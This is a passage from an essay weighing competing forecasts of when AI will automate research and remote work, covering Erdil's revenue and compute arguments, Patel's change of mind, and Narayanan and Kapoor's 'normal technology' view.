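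Picking the right research idea requires judgement, and sceptics expect AI to fail at it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the coauthors recorded their expectations before giving agents real research questions. Seven expected a lack of creativity and judgement to be the main cause if the agents missed the highest standard. Only one expected it to be poor execution.

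The agents did fall short, but Narayanan, whose group studies such limitations, thinks AI may overcome them soon and doesn't base his argument on them. Naam relies more on present weakness. He calculates that, at 80% success, the tasks in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 times as long as those OpenAI's agents managed on the company's own research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) had already made a sceptical case against self-improving AI.

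Another critic, Cindy Wu, told Patel that choosing what to measure is most of the work of building AGI. A system trained to raise a badly chosen number will raise it without getting better at anything useful, and good measures depend on good data. Patel responded partly with an experiment. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, than better model designs did. Most of the gain from data came from better filtering and text written by other models. Machine-learning researchers already do this work, and they don't need to be experts in law or medicine to do it.

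This partly answers Erdil's worry about data as well as Wu's, because AI could take over the filtering. But if nobody has recorded how a good nurse handles a frightened patient, better filtering of public text can't supply that information.

The best evidence would come from a company that automated most of its research while its supply of chips grew slowly. If AI led 90% of Anthropic's research and progress was still only two or three times as fast as before, Erdil's bottlenecks would be the natural explanation. They would look much less important if progress kept speeding up as AI led more of the research. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose by about 25 percentage points in six months, so this could become clear fairly soon.

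### Erdil's case for a long wait, and how far he has moved

In April 2025, Erdil's median forecast for the full automation of remote work, meaning everything people can do from home on a computer, was about twenty years. He called himself relatively bearish compared with the field, but not with the wider world. He noted that the economist William Nordhaus still thought there might be more than a hundred years left.

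He objected to the way people extend trends, because AI had clearly become more impressive but nobody knew how impressive it had to be before it could do every remote job. He measured its progress by revenue instead. American remote jobs pay about $7.4 trillion a year. Multiplying by four for the whole world gives about $30 trillion, which he cut to $20 trillion because poorer countries have fewer such jobs. He counted remote work as automated once AI revenue reached that level.

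The chipmaker NVIDIA sold about $100 billion of AI chips in 2024. To reach $20 trillion, that figure has to double between seven and eight times. At roughly the recent pace of one doubling a year, this would take seven or eight years. But fast growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion, and has doubled at most twice more since 2000 after inflation. Even with a mild slowdown, where the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 30% longer than the one before, reaching $20 trillion would take more than 21 years.

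Erdil also compared computing power with brains, assuming that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second and that AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the workers it replaced. At the end of 2024, all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, the equivalent of four million brains. He calculated that in twenty years, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains.

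He didn't expect AI to stay much faster or cheaper than people, either. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at longer research tasks. People evolved under little pressure to be good at arithmetic, so machines easily beat them at it. The machines' advantage shrinks as they take on work that human brains do well.

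These arguments are much stronger about how soon AI will *do* all remote work than about how soon it will be *able* to. A system that could do any remote job would meet many definitions of AGI even if the world had only enough chips to run four million copies. It would also meet them if its revenue lagged behind its ability because customers were still deciding whether to buy. Erdil's reasoning is therefore compatible with AGI, defined by capability, arriving well before his date.

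AI companies' revenue has grown faster than forecasters expected, and its growth hasn't slowed so far, so anyone making Erdil's argument today has to predict a future slowdown. Erdil used NVIDIA data rather than these companies' revenue, and a bad year could still come, as it did for internet companies after a decade of doubling.

His own forecast has moved as well:

| | April 2025 | November 2026 |
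|---|---|---|
| Main milestone | Full automation of remote work | Full automation |
| Median date | About 2045 | 2040 |
| Chance of rapid progress through AI's own research | About 10% within ten years | 10% to 20% within three years |

The milestones aren't quite the same, so the change in date is approximate. If "full automation" includes physical work, his forecast has moved by more than five years. A chapter of Patel's April 2025 interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". He made the best-known argument for multi-decade timelines, but he now expects full automation in about fourteen years.

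Erdil's two recent numbers also show how much his forecast depends on research feedback. If there is a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 that automates everything, and a 50% chance of full automation by 2040, then the years from 2029 to 2040 add only 30 percentage points. Without an early explosion, the chance of full automation by 2040 is 37.5% (0.3 ÷ 0.8), and at the same yearly rate it would reach 50% around 2045. Someone who ruled out an early explosion but otherwise agreed with Erdil would still be close to "decades away".

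### Do tasks add up to jobs?

Narayanan predicts AI will eventually do anything people understand well enough to specify as a task. People will do the work between those tasks, which is essential but hard to write down. In an accounting firm, this might mean noticing that a client has asked the wrong question, or knowing which partner has to hear about a problem first. As AI does more of the specified work, the work left to people will increasingly limit how fast the firm can operate. He thinks even automating 100% of the tasks in most desk jobs wouldn't cause a sudden change.

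He cites software as a precedent. In 2025, many people expected that once AI wrote nearly all the code, output would grow enormously and programmers would become obsolete. AI now writes more or less that much of the code at many companies. They still need programmers, they release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. The study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found a much larger rise in coding than in releases, fits this account.

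Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have built a broader theory on the same idea. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish progress in AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications, and they expect the full economic effect to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing may have misunderstood the theory. It doesn't depend on AI being bad at things, so better models don't refute it.

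Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, which took a long time to spread partly because factory owners had to work out what to do differently once they had it. The usual reply is that software spreads much faster. The recent jump in revenue supports this, since companies are paying for AI they use. But a hospital can buy AI in an afternoon and still take ten years to change who is allowed to sign a prescription.

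The better reply is that a capable enough AI might work that out too. Managers, consultants and engineers redesign organisations today, and if AI can do their jobs, it can help remove the obstacles to its own use. Narayanan would answer that much of this work can't be specified, and that people should deliberately keep some of it. He considers the human bottleneck essential for staying in control of AI, and he would rather regulate a fully closed loop of AI building AI than limit computing power.

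Fixing the definition removes part of the disagreement. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task, whether or not anyone used them, so their milestone doesn't depend on how quickly people adopt AI or which work they choose to keep. The remaining disagreement is about whether AI will be able to do work that is hard to specify. "Every task" in the Grace survey includes that work, while Narayanan's "100% task automation" leaves it out, so he can expect 100% task automation soon and still think the Grace milestone is far off.

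Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated much of this on Bankless' *LIMITLESS* in June 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, but the two views make different predictions. Narayanan expects no sudden jump as AI's share of research work approaches 100%, whereas Kokotajlo expects progress to take off then. Outside AI companies, a useful sign to watch for would be an ordinary firm that runs for a year with AI in every desk job and nobody fixing the AI's mistakes.

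### What changed Patel's mind

Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, he thought AI might be only a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, from matching the best human AI researchers. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027.

He says which evidence influenced him. Two years earlier, he had asked Dario Amodei why language models, which know so much about many subjects, didn't connect ideas from different fields and make discoveries. In 2026 they began doing so in mathematics on a large scale, which removed an objection he had raised before he knew the outcome. He also relied on the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic and on METR's estimate, which suggested that something similar was starting to happen in AI research.

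Patel still thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything and lack basic learning abilities. When a reader asked whether he had a "real job" in which he used AI, he agreed that people are wrong to think GPT-6 can automate all office work. He used to think the problem of poor learning had to be solved before AI could transform the world, but he now expects AI to become an excellent researcher first and then solve that problem.

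This makes his forecast much easier to criticise usefully than a date given without an explanation. The forecast would be in doubt if METR lowered its estimate for Anthropic, or if automated research kept producing small efficiencies but nothing that helped AI to learn on the job. A reader who doesn't think AI research resembles mathematics can reject the forecast at that step and still accept the rest of his evidence.

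The essay is also one person's opinion, formed over three months in which he talked a great deal with people who expect AGI soon. He wrote much of it with the help of Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The argument may still be right, but his change of view and the *AI 2027* forecast shouldn't count as independent evidence.

### The best case for decades

People can accept everything AI has done and still expect AGI to take decades, because a demanding definition isn't met until AI meets its hardest requirement. An AI that beats every mathematician but can't learn a job doesn't qualify, and no measured trend shows when it will learn one. If the missing piece is a new concept, as Russell believes, more computing power may not supply it. AI systems that do research might find it, but they are strongest where a computer can quickly check the answer, and checking whether a system can learn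 a job over months takes months.

They can add that the industry's growth depends on enormous spending, which may slow before anyone finds the answer. Erdil mentioned that the share of American income that goes to workers has barely changed. Extending that trend would give a date a century or more away. He didn't rely on it, but it shows that the forecast depends largely on which trend is chosen.

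This argument fits the median expert on the LEAP panel, whose overall 50% date is around 2057. It supports a long wait better than any particular date. "Nobody knows how to do this yet" was also true of proving the Navier–Stokes result in 2024, when researchers' median forecast for solving such a problem was thirty years away. Anyone confident of a wait of twenty years or more has to believe that the missing ability will remain missing despite a research effort far larger than any before it, with AI doing a growing share of the work. That could happen, as robots have been clumsy for decades despite a great deal of effort.

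Patel and Kokotajlo agree with many of the sceptics that today's systems lack something important. Their dates are earlier mainly because they expect AI to supply it:

| | Can today's methods get there? | Will AI speed up AI research sharply? | Do tasks add up to jobs? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Not alone, but AI will soon fix their weaknesses | Yes, probably from 2027 | Yes, once AI learns quickly from experience | Superintelligence in 2027 |
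| Patel | No, they lack basic learning abilities | Yes, about six years of progress in one | Not yet, but soon after the speed-up | By 2030 |
| Erdil, 2026 | Only with far more chips and data | Probably not: 10% to 20% in three years | Yes, as AI spreads through the economy | 2040 for full automation |
| Erdil, 2025 | Only with far more chips and data | Unlikely: about 10% in ten years | Yes, but slowly, because real work is messy | About 2045 for remote work |
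| Narayanan and Kapoor | Weak in creativity and judgement, perhaps not for long | No, people remain the bottleneck | No, people do the work in between | Decades for the economic effects; no date for AGI |
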